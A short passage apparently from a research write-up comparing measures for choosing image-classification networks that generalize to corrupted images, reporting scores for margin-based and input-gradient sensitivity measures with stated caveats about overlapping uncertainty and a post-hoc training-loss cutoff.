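None of their measures divides the margin by the norm product. The closest one divides the length of the whole weight vector by the margin, and it scored almost zero on clean images and −0.027 on corrupted ones.

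A measure of local sensitivity did better at picking a single network with a small gap on altered images. Nakai and colleagues scored each choice from 0 for the best available network to 1 for the worst. Choosing the network whose loss had the smallest gradient with respect to the input scored 0.135 on average, against 0.178 for choosing by accuracy on clean validation images and 0.394 for choosing at random. The uncertainty ranges of the first two averages overlap, and the comparison includes only networks with a training loss of at most 0.01, a limit Nakai and colleagues had not set in advance.
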